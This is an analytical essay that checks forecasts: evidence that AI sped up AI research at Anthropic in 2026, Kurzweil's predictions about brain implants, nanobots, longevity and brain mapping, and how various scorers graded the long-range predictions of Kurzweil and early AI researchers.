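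Walsh argued that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at learning. He considered this one of his strongest arguments against Chalmers's second premise, and wrote in 2016 that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance had come from human effort. That was fair at the time but is now out of date. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that beat human experts on an AI safety research problem, and others that in some situations predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work. Walsh's point that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess has held up better. It counts against forecasts that rely on processor speed alone, including some of Kurzweil's.

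### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

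METR tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

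These figures measure how fast the models improved, not how much of the improvement was due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace may be slower for messier work.

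METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters because so much depends on chips and experiments, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. He also explains that many outsiders had expected less acceleration because they could see only Anthropic's public models. Those models could suggest a single jump and otherwise unchanged progress, whereas the unreleased models show a faster trend. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

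Company records show how much work AI does, but not how much it speeds up research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Such numbers can rise because AI makes low-value work easy enough to be worth doing.

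Staff estimates are much higher. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic employees say informally that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12. There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging its effect on them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

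Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a figure around 10 is nevertheless about right. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute, so doubling it requires software to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

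The agreement with the employees' 12 is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on the assumption that labour counts for half of research input. On that assumption, labour must speed up 6.3 times to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. The required speed-up is 3.7 times if labour counts for 70%, and 21 times if it counts for 30%. In all three cases, doubling overall progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity.

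Statements by the company and its executives are even weaker evidence. In August Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Later, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already passed that threshold.

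Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a September essay, writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been the primary driver of recent advances, according to the summary in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's figures don't support that. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for about 40% of the current pace. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

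Forecasts based on the METR assessment shouldn't count as further evidence of a speed-up. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030 and cites the assessment in support. Cotra and Lifland also cite it in support of their own forecasts. If METR's estimate is wrong, all three will need to revise their views.

Even a real doubling would not prove that the loop can sustain itself. A one-off boost to research effort raises the growth rate only for a while, because the company uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. In September 2026 they estimated that the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point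 compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with 4 times at 15%.

The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it may have the same bias as other staff impressions. It is also an average over a period when the return was rising, and Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's results that each point now adds more than it used to. If the return has passed 15%, progress should keep accelerating even in a year when computing power hardly grows. AI companies are adding chips so quickly that such a year is unlikely soon, so researchers will have to estimate how much the new chips contribute and subtract it.

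## Checking the forecast that people will merge with machines

Even if AGI arrives by 2029, the merger Kurzweil forecasts would also need progress in surgery, neuroscience and medicine. Those fields have been moving much more slowly than AI.

### Kurzweil's sequence and how it has changed

Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, describes a series of "bridges" to a much longer life. He expects new drugs to keep people alive through the 2020s. Around 2030, the most diligent people will reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds a year or more to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In the 2030s, nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the blood, will take over much of the work of the immune system and the organs. A digital extension in the cloud will do most of a person's thinking,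 and by the mid-2040s people will be able to back up their minds. NAB Amplify quotes a TED talk in which he says nanobots will also provide the connection to the cloud.

| Step | Earlier version | Recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobots in the brain | Late 2020s, or about 2030 | 2030s |
| Longevity escape velocity | By 2011 | Between 2029 and 2035 |
| A model of the whole brain | Every region understood by 2025 | Mid-2040s |
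| Gain in intelligence by 2045 | A billionfold | A millionfold |

The two figures in the last row measure different things. In an earlier interview with WNYC Studios, Kurzweil applied the billionfold gain to "the overall intelligence of the human/machine civilization". Data centres could produce that gain without implants. The recent millionfold gain applies to people's own intelligence, so it requires a merger.

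The predicted size of the nanobots has also shrunk. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described robots "measured in microns" and wanted billions of them in the brain's capillaries. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes a 2024 interview in which he calls them "robots the size of molecules". A micron is about a thousand times the width of a small molecule. Kurzweil may have been speaking loosely, but a robot the size of a small molecule would have no room for a radio or a processor.

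Kurzweil also often says that phones already extend our brains, and by that definition the merger has happened. His forecast in a March 2025 talk, transcribed on *Ray Kurzweil*, is a better test. He said that by the 2030s people won't know whether an answer came from their own brain or from the AI attached to it. No existing device comes close to this.

### What brain implants can do

On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a disc of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, was the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. He can now move a cursor by intending to move it. In *The Merge*, Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg".

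The implant has 1,024 electrodes. Neuralink reported 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. In July 2026 it showed one of them steering an electric wheelchair, though 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), an overview from a Chinese business site, points out that the company is still at the clinical validation stage. Neuralink is also running a trial in which the implant turns imagined speech into audible words, but Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* notes that peer-reviewed data are still pending.

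Regulators approved simpler implants long ago. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which use about two dozen electrodes to restore hearing, and surgeons fit deep-brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. In April 2025 US regulators cleared a thin film of 1,024 electrodes from Precision Neuroscience, but only for up to 30 days in the body. Doctors justify the risk of surgery because these devices treat an illness or a disability.

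Neuralink says Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second in a test of hitting targets with a cursor, while its staff reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Speech carries roughly 39 bits per second. The implant is a big improvement for a man who used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth, but it offers no speed advantage to someone with working hands. Kurzweil accepts that implants must get faster and expects that they will by the 2030s.

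More electrodes may not be enough to merge people with machines. The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour of every kind, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at about 10 bits per second. If the limit lies in the brain, a faster connection won't raise a person's output much, and the extra thinking will have to happen outside the brain, as Kurzweil proposes. But it is hard to say what would make the result a smarter person rather than a person with a very good assistant.

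The merger would also require sending information into the brain. Arbaugh's implant only reads signals and sends them out, though Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". Cochlear implants do send signals in, because researchers know roughly how the auditory nerve represents sound. Kurzweil expects people to download knowledge, but nobody knows what pattern of stimulation would give someone a working knowledge of French.

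The physical gap is easier to calculate. The forecast in Kurzweil's 2005 book requires billions of nanobots, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The table starts from 1,024 electrodes at the end of 2026. Its slow rate comes from Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s.

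| Points of contact | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 2046 | 2170s |
| One per neuron | 26 | 2053 | 2220s |
| One per connection | 37 | 2063 | 2290s |

Neuralink plans to go faster. In June 2025 it announced a target of 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which means doubling about every eight months. Another ten years at that rate, which goes well beyond anything the company has promised, would give a billion channels by about 2038, in time for Kurzweil's forecast. But a robot has to place every thread through a hole in the skull. Kurzweil expects a different technology to take over, and never expected surgical implants to reach that scale.

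### Nanobots in animals and in people

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil preferred nanobots to surgical implants because an implant can go in only one place, or at most a few, whereas nanobots could take up "billions or trillions of positions". People would swallow or inject them and could later order them to leave. He thought the remaining obstacles were size and cost, because scientists at the Max Planck Institute had already built transistors that could detect a neuron's firing or trigger it, and had used them to control a living leech.

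The nanoparticles doctors use have no motor, computer or radio. The COVID-19 vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer carry their genetic instructions in tiny balls of fat, and some cancer drugs are packaged in similar particles.

Animal experiments have gone further. In 2018 researchers injected mice with folded sheets of DNA that opened inside tumours and released a clotting agent. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich steered magnetic capsules through the blood vessels of pigs. The same year Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported an experiment quite close to Kurzweil's idea. The group attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices into an inflamed part of the brain. Light from outside the skull powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons.

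The MIT result is evidence that devices can enter the brain without surgery, but these devices do not read neurons, communicate with one another or connect to a computer. No one has shown a device that does all three from inside a capillary in any animal, so there is no performance trend to extrapolate. Linden (2011) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that nanobots in the brain would create full-immersion virtual reality "by the late 2020s". No human trial is under way, so this will almost certainly not happen by then.

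His argument for the date has changed too. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected mature nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. He based this on the steady shrinking of electronic and mechanical parts, and parts did keep shrinking. But the forecast also required structures that could assemble other structures, which he acknowledged nobody had built. Nanobots now come after human-level AI in his sequence, so the forecast depends more heavily on AI to invent them.

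### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

Unlike a link to the cloud, a backup of a mind requires a complete map of the brain. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that scientists had modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and would understand all of them in detail "within two decades". Those two decades ended in 2025, and neuroscientists are still very far from that understanding.

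At the end of 2025, the largest complete wiring diagrams of brains were of fruit flies. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of an adult fly's brain includes about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons and two million times as many connections.

The first complete map of a nervous system, a worm's 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. Over the 38 years it took to get from the worm to the fly, the number of neurons mapped doubled almost nine times, or once every 4.3 years. Mapping a human brain would take another 19 doublings, which at that pace would finish in about 2107. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and AI could well speed up the work. Software traced most of the fly's neurons, but people spent about 33 years of combined work correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million years of work,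 though AI might do nearly all of it.

Even with AI, researchers would still need to image the tissue. When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, imaging it took 326 days and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. The researchers also had to cut the sample into thousands of slices, whereas Kurzweil wants to back up living people.

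Even a complete map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to build a working copy, because it leaves out a lot, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. The worm's wiring has been public for forty years, and no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. Maps are still useful, since a simple simulation based on the fly's map correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

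### A year of life for every year that passes

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that "we're adding almost a half a year every year" to the human life span, and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. The blogger Luu checked the starting figure and found that life expectancy was rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States, by 0.1 in groups that already lived longest, and by 0.3 worldwide, where much of the increase came from poor countries catching up.

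A rise from half a year to a full year in a decade implies that the gain doubles every ten years. At that rate, starting from the correct figures, the gain would reach a full year in about 2018 for the world, 2024 for the United States and 2034 for the longest-lived groups. A bad measurement therefore explains some of the error, but the larger problem is that the gain did not double.

US life expectancy was about 77 in 2001 and 79 in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an average gain of 0.09 years per year. The United Nations puts the world figure at 73.3 in 2024, up 8.4 years since 1995, or 0.29 per year. Kurzweil has objected that he means remaining life expectancy, not life expectancy at birth. For Americans aged 65, remaining life expectancy rose from 17.6 years in 2000 to 19.7 in 2024, also about 0.09 per year.

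His own figure has also dropped. In a June 2024 essay for The Economist, which Bownds (2024) reprints, he wrote that progress gives the average American or Briton six to seven extra weeks of life a year, about a quarter of what he claimed in 2001. That same month, he said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that people get back about four months. He explained in 2025 that four months is the most someone diligent about health and nutrition can get, but he gave no data for such people. If escape velocity applies only to them, we can't tell from national statistics whether it has been reached.

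Short-term figures can wrongly seem to support him. US life expectancy rose by 1.1 years in 2022, which technically meets the definition of escape velocity, but the country was recovering from the pandemic. Life expectancy in 2024 was 0.1 years above its previous peak of 78.9 years in 2014.

Kurzweil's essay also gives a more exact test by defining the goal as the point where ageing no longer raises a person's annual chance of dying. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so to cancel that out, the death rate at each age must fall by 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8%, every year. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the US death rate, adjusted for age, fell by 4.6% in 2025. That was an excellent year, but the fall was only a little over half of what escape velocity requires. The total fall over the eleven years from 2014 was about 5%.

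| Year of forecast | Date for escape velocity | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | 2029 to 2035 | 5 to 11 |
| 2026 | About 2032 | 6 |

Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than one year per year. That was true from 2001 to 2016, when the date moved back 18 years in 15. Since then it has moved back only about three years in ten, so it is now getting closer. A forecast Kurzweil made about himself has already failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

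Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) highlights Kurzweil's claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. The claim follows from longevity escape velocity, so it isn't separate evidence for it. If ageing stopped at 30 and the yearly risk of death stayed at one in 1,000, about 38% of 30-year-olds would reach 1,000.

### Would superintelligent AI speed up biology?

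Kurzweil can reply that past trends are irrelevant because human researchers produced them, whereas a superintelligence could test millions of molecules in simulation, design the nanobots and work out how the brain stores knowledge. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulators will produce in hours some key safety and efficacy data that clinical trials typically take years to collect. AI's achievements in mathematics in 2026 are a reason to take this argument seriously.

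But a computer can check a proof as soon as AI writes it, while testing a drug means giving it to people and waiting. Rentosertib, the drug Kurzweil used as his example in 2024, shows how long this takes. It comes from Insilico Medicine and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says its AI took about 18 months to find a biological target and a molecule, and finished in early 2021. The first volunteers took the drug late that year, and phase 2 trials began in 2023. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose slightly at the highest dose and fell slightly on placebo. The first phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

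The whole process will therefore have taken ten or eleven years, of which AI discovery took one and a half. An AI that found the molecule instantly would have saved about a seventh of the time. A drug that enters its first human trial now and moves at the same pace will reach patients in about 2035, the last year of Kurzweil's range. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that most work against ageing is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age.

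Better AI would help most by choosing better drug candidates, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If it doubled the success rate, twice as many drugs would reach patients, but each would still take as long to get there.

Regulators can move faster when they have to. Kurzweil often cites Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which he says took two days and simulated trials. Moderna did design the vaccine in about two days, but it then ran trials on people, with 30,000 in the final one, and US authorisation came eleven months after the design. That is very fast, but a vaccine trial can produce results within months because researchers can soon see who catches the virus. To test a drug against ageing, researchers have to wait for people to age, unless regulators accept an early measurement instead, and researchers haven't agreed on one that reliably predicts a longer life.

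Simulation could remove the wait only if it were accurate enough to replace people in trials. Kurzweil's plan starts with single proteins, where AI already does very well, and goes on to groups of proteins, parts of cells, whole cells, tissues, organs and finally the body. He accepts that the larger simulations need much more laboratory research first. Regulators would also want to compare the simulator's predictions with the results of real trials before relying on it.

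Devices also take years to develop and test. Neuralink took about eight years to reach its first patient and is still running trials after ten. In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that an implanted chip for delivering drugs could be on the market by 2008, and that later versions might serve as an artificial pancreas. In 2025 he showed an audience the artificial pancreas he wears outside his body for his diabetes. Nanobots would avoid surgery, but a trial would still have to show that billions of them could stay in a healthy person's brain for years without causing strokes.

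AGI in 2029 would therefore make the merger more likely, but still not likely by Kurzweil's dates. Two early signs would be good reasons to reconsider those dates: a regulator approving a drug on simulated evidence instead of a phase 3 trial, and a first human trial of injected devices that both read and stimulate neurons. Both probably need to happen by the early 2030s for his schedule to hold.

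## Scoring the long-range predictions whose dates have passed

In October 2010 Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% of them right. In 2022 the blogger Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% right. Both men graded claim by claim, so the difference must come from which claims they graded and how they interpreted them.

### How to score a forecaster

Scoring starts with collecting every dated claim in a book or a period, including the dull ones. A forecaster who has published 500 predictions can point to 20 good ones even if the other 480 failed.

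The scorer then has to split compound claims, and the way they are split affects the result. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009, and in October he counted 147. Stuart Armstrong, Sotala's co-author, divided the same material into 172 statements. One passage predicted "intelligent roads" on which cars would drive themselves, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is wrong if scored as one claim and half right if scored as two, although the correct half was easy to predict. Splitting can also turn one insight into many correct predictions, since someone who is right about chip prices can make the same prediction separately for laptops, phones and supercomputers.

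Scorers should set their rules before anyone looks at the results. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) lists the rules Armstrong gave his judges. The judges were to count a prediction as true if it came true by the end of 2011, which allowed it to be two years late. They were to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and to give no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous wording. They were not to penalise trivial predictions, so the results measure only accuracy.

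Each prediction needs more than one judge because people read words like "routinely" differently. Armstrong gave each judge the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early couldn't pick only the easy ones. One reader suggested also showing some judges the opposite of each prediction, since people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

The last step, which hardly anyone takes for Kurzweil, is to compare the forecaster's record with a simple baseline, such as other people's forecasts from the same year or the assumption that little will change.

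### From 86% to 7%

| Scorer | Predictions graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine judges, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 judges, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, mostly for 2019 | 7% | 93% |

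In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil rated 115 of his 147 predictions correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His 86% success rate combines the first two groups. The panel rows for *Assessing Kurzweil* combine "true" with "weakly true", and "false" with "weakly false". The panel's nine judges made 531 judgements. A separate group from Youtopia, a volunteering site, was harsher than the panel.

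Kurzweil and the nine judges disagree by 44 points about the same predictions mainly because he reads the wording more generously. Lateness does not explain the gap, because by "essentially correct" he means likely to come true within a year or two, and the judges also allowed two years. Kurzweil had predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. He cites an estimate of about 30 per home, adds the ones in the family car, notes that luxury cars have more, and marks the prediction essentially correct. He also cites a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as evidence that people commonly wear computers "embedded in clothing".

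Vague wording leaves room for dispute about whether a prediction came true. Kurzweil had written that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he insists that they were. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) replies that they were a niche product, and cites a market survey's forecast that they would reach only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015. Kurzweil's own essay quotes a similar 6% forecast in his defence.

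Some of his correct predictions were also close to true when he made them. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. His admirers can point to smartphones, but IEEE Spectrum observes that many people in that audience probably already had one in their pocket. He made his celebrated 1990 prediction of a networked society after the French had installed almost three million Minitel terminals, which they used to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

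Most people who grade their own forecasts seem to do well. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports that 66% of his forecasts from the 1990s were correct and 22% essentially correct. The total, 88%, is almost exactly Kurzweil's figure.

Kurzweil's score, the share of judgements that were true or weakly true, falls from 42% for predictions 10 years ahead to 24% for predictions 20 years ahead. Armstrong's 34 judges made 3,078 judgements of the 2019 statements: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 50% false. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* reports that the judges were told to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved much of the world's teaching online.

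If "weakly true" counts as a miss, 24% becomes 12%, already close to Luu's 7%. Luu rated 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with some arguable cases he had left out. He reads every claim strictly, so a prediction that two things will happen fails if only one does. He took the predictions from a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, had linked to when repeating the 86%. Only about 15 items on that list are for 2009, and about 40 are for 2019, so the 86% and the 7% mostly describe different predictions.

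Luu also objects to Armstrong's method of adding up all the votes. He instead averaged the votes for each 2019 statement and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". But averaging pulls results toward the middle. If two thirds of the judges call a statement true and the rest call it false, it averages out as weakly true. Averaging also rounds only 32 statements (30%) to "false", although half of the votes were for "false". The missing votes that worry Luu matter little here, because 24 of the 34 judges graded every statement, and leaving out those who had skipped around did not change the totals.

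His objection to the 2009 panel is stronger. Only one judge graded all 172 statements, and another graded only ten, so a few people had a large influence. The panel's 42% could easily be off by ten points, but not by enough to reach 86%.

### Three predictions and their graders

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be "disappearing", with short-range wireless links between keyboards, printers and displays. He marked this correct because he had not said that the cables would be gone. Armstrong, grading a small sample by himself before he recruited the panel, looked at the cables around his desk and called it weakly true. Luu called it false, and added that it was still false in 2022. All three agree about the facts but disagree about whether "disappearing" means that cables were becoming less common or that they were mostly gone. Even a finding that half of all printers were wireless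 would not have resolved this, because Kurzweil gave no percentage to compare it with.

Kurzweil's prediction about privacy was one of his successes. He wrote that in 2019 people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases stored practically their every move, and that privacy would be a major political issue. The 34 judges gave this an average of 1.4, where 1 is true and 5 is false. Of the 105 statements, only the prediction that an underclass would still exist scored better. Armstrong considers the privacy prediction far from trivial for 1999. The worry was not new, since the head of Sun Microsystems had told reporters that January that people had no privacy left, but Kurzweil was right about the encryption and the scale of the tracking. Luu nevertheless marked the privacy item on his list wrong. Wikipedia had combined it with a claim that cameras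 would watch all public places and workplaces and keep a permanent record, which was true only in some places.

Every grader except Kurzweil judged that the virtual-reality predictions had failed. He had predicted that virtual environments "with full visual realism" would replace online chat rooms by 2009. Kurzweil marks this correct, citing Skype, Cisco's videoconferencing rooms and a system in his own office that makes him appear to stand behind a distant podium. He adds that no other speaker in the world has such a system in their office, but a system that rare is weak evidence that virtual environments had replaced chat rooms.

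The judges agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements about 2019, and rated all five false. These statements predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically in the room, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. People would use it for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it even when their partner was nearby. The five failures are not independent, since anyone who overestimated virtual touch in 1999 would have got most of them wrong.

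### What a simple baseline would have scored

*Assessing Kurzweil* says even 30% accuracy is much better than chance, because there are far more ways for a specific prediction to be false than true. But chance is a weak standard, since anyone who knows a little about the world can beat random guesses. One reader proposed using a psychic's 1998 book as a control group. It predicted a cure for most cancers by 2008, and 128 megabytes of memory in the average computer, which was far too little.

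A harder test compares Kurzweil with someone who read his book in 1999 and answered "no" to every prediction. By the judges' votes, this person would have been right 46% of the time about 2009, slightly more often than Kurzweil. For 2019, they would have been right 65% of the time, compared with 24% for Kurzweil. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because doubting a specific claim is easier than inventing one. An investor could still profit from a list of predictions if only a quarter came true, provided those were the surprising ones. Luu thinks the successes were mostly dull, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse.

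At least one of Kurzweil's predictions was not dull. He predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks did take over AI, which few people expected in 1999. Luu marks the prediction wrong because genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, did not become nearly as important. His rule is consistent, but here it gives no credit for the part about neural networks, which was the most valuable forecast on the list.

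Kurzweil's 7% also looks less bad beside Luu's other scores. Under the same strict reading, the business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kaku had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous" in a 1997 book, but his scepticism did not make him a better forecaster. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50%, but he made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own field. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets. He usually bets against other people's rash claims. This is a good way to be right, but it would rarely warn anyone of a large change.

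### Is Kurzweil right but early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions are right except for their dates. He makes the same argument about his bet with Kapor. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but says that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics expect him to be wrong by centuries.

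Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. Some of the predictions are already easy to check.

| Prediction for 2019 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People routinely use translation software in conversation | Largely true |
| People begin to have deep relationships with artificial personalities | True |
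| Software creates its own art and music | True |
| Speech and gestures have replaced keyboards | False |
| Paper books and documents are almost obsolete | False |
| People may not drive on highways unassisted | False |
| Household robots are everywhere, and reliable | False |
| Carbon nanotubes are the main material for computing | False |
| $4,000 in 1999 money buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | False |

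The prediction in the last row is false. After inflation, $4,000 is now about $7,800. At Epoch AI's average prices for the end of 2025, that bought between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second, which is 14 to 28 times less than predicted.

The three claims that have come true are about software, and most of the failures are about physical things or people's habits. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed the same pattern in 2020, writing that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. This is a reason to take his forecast of AGI more seriously than his overall score suggests, while expecting AGI to arrive later than he predicts. It also counts against his forecast of the merger, because nanobots and longevity belong to the areas where he does worst.

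"Right but early" is also a generous standard. Most of Kurzweil's predictions would stay true once they came true, so his score can hardly fall, and any forecaster who predicts a lot of new technology will look better if the scorer waits long enough. For someone deciding when to start a company or retrain for another job, a forecast that is ten years early is wrong. Kurzweil should agree, since he says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing.

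### Simon, Minsky, Good, Moravec and Vinge

AI researchers were making confident forecasts decades before Kurzweil. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, predicted that ten people working together for a summer would make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement. Armstrong and colleagues use this prediction as a case study because the people who made it were as expert as anyone alive and were still badly wrong.

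| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
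| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999: general-purpose robots about as clever as lizards | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs. Both of their predictions in the table came true after about 40 years instead of the 10 they expected. The date for the theorem is a matter of judgment, because a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996, but a strict judge might accept only the famous theorems of 2026. Simon's much broader forecast of 1965 is now more than 40 years overdue, although it looks less absurd than it did even five years ago.

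In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as predicting that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. This forecast is better known than the one in his 1967 book, but he later disputed the quotation, so it is fairer to judge him by the book.

Good at least indicated a probability. If "more probably than not" meant 60%, his failure was mild, with a squared error of 0.36 compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50%.

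Moravec was right about the hardware. He expected his lizard-like robots of 2010 to need about 3 billion instructions per second. Ordinary computers were much faster than that by then, but the robots had not arrived. Long-range AI forecasters have repeatedly extrapolated computing power with some success, then wrongly assumed that the ability would arrive with it.

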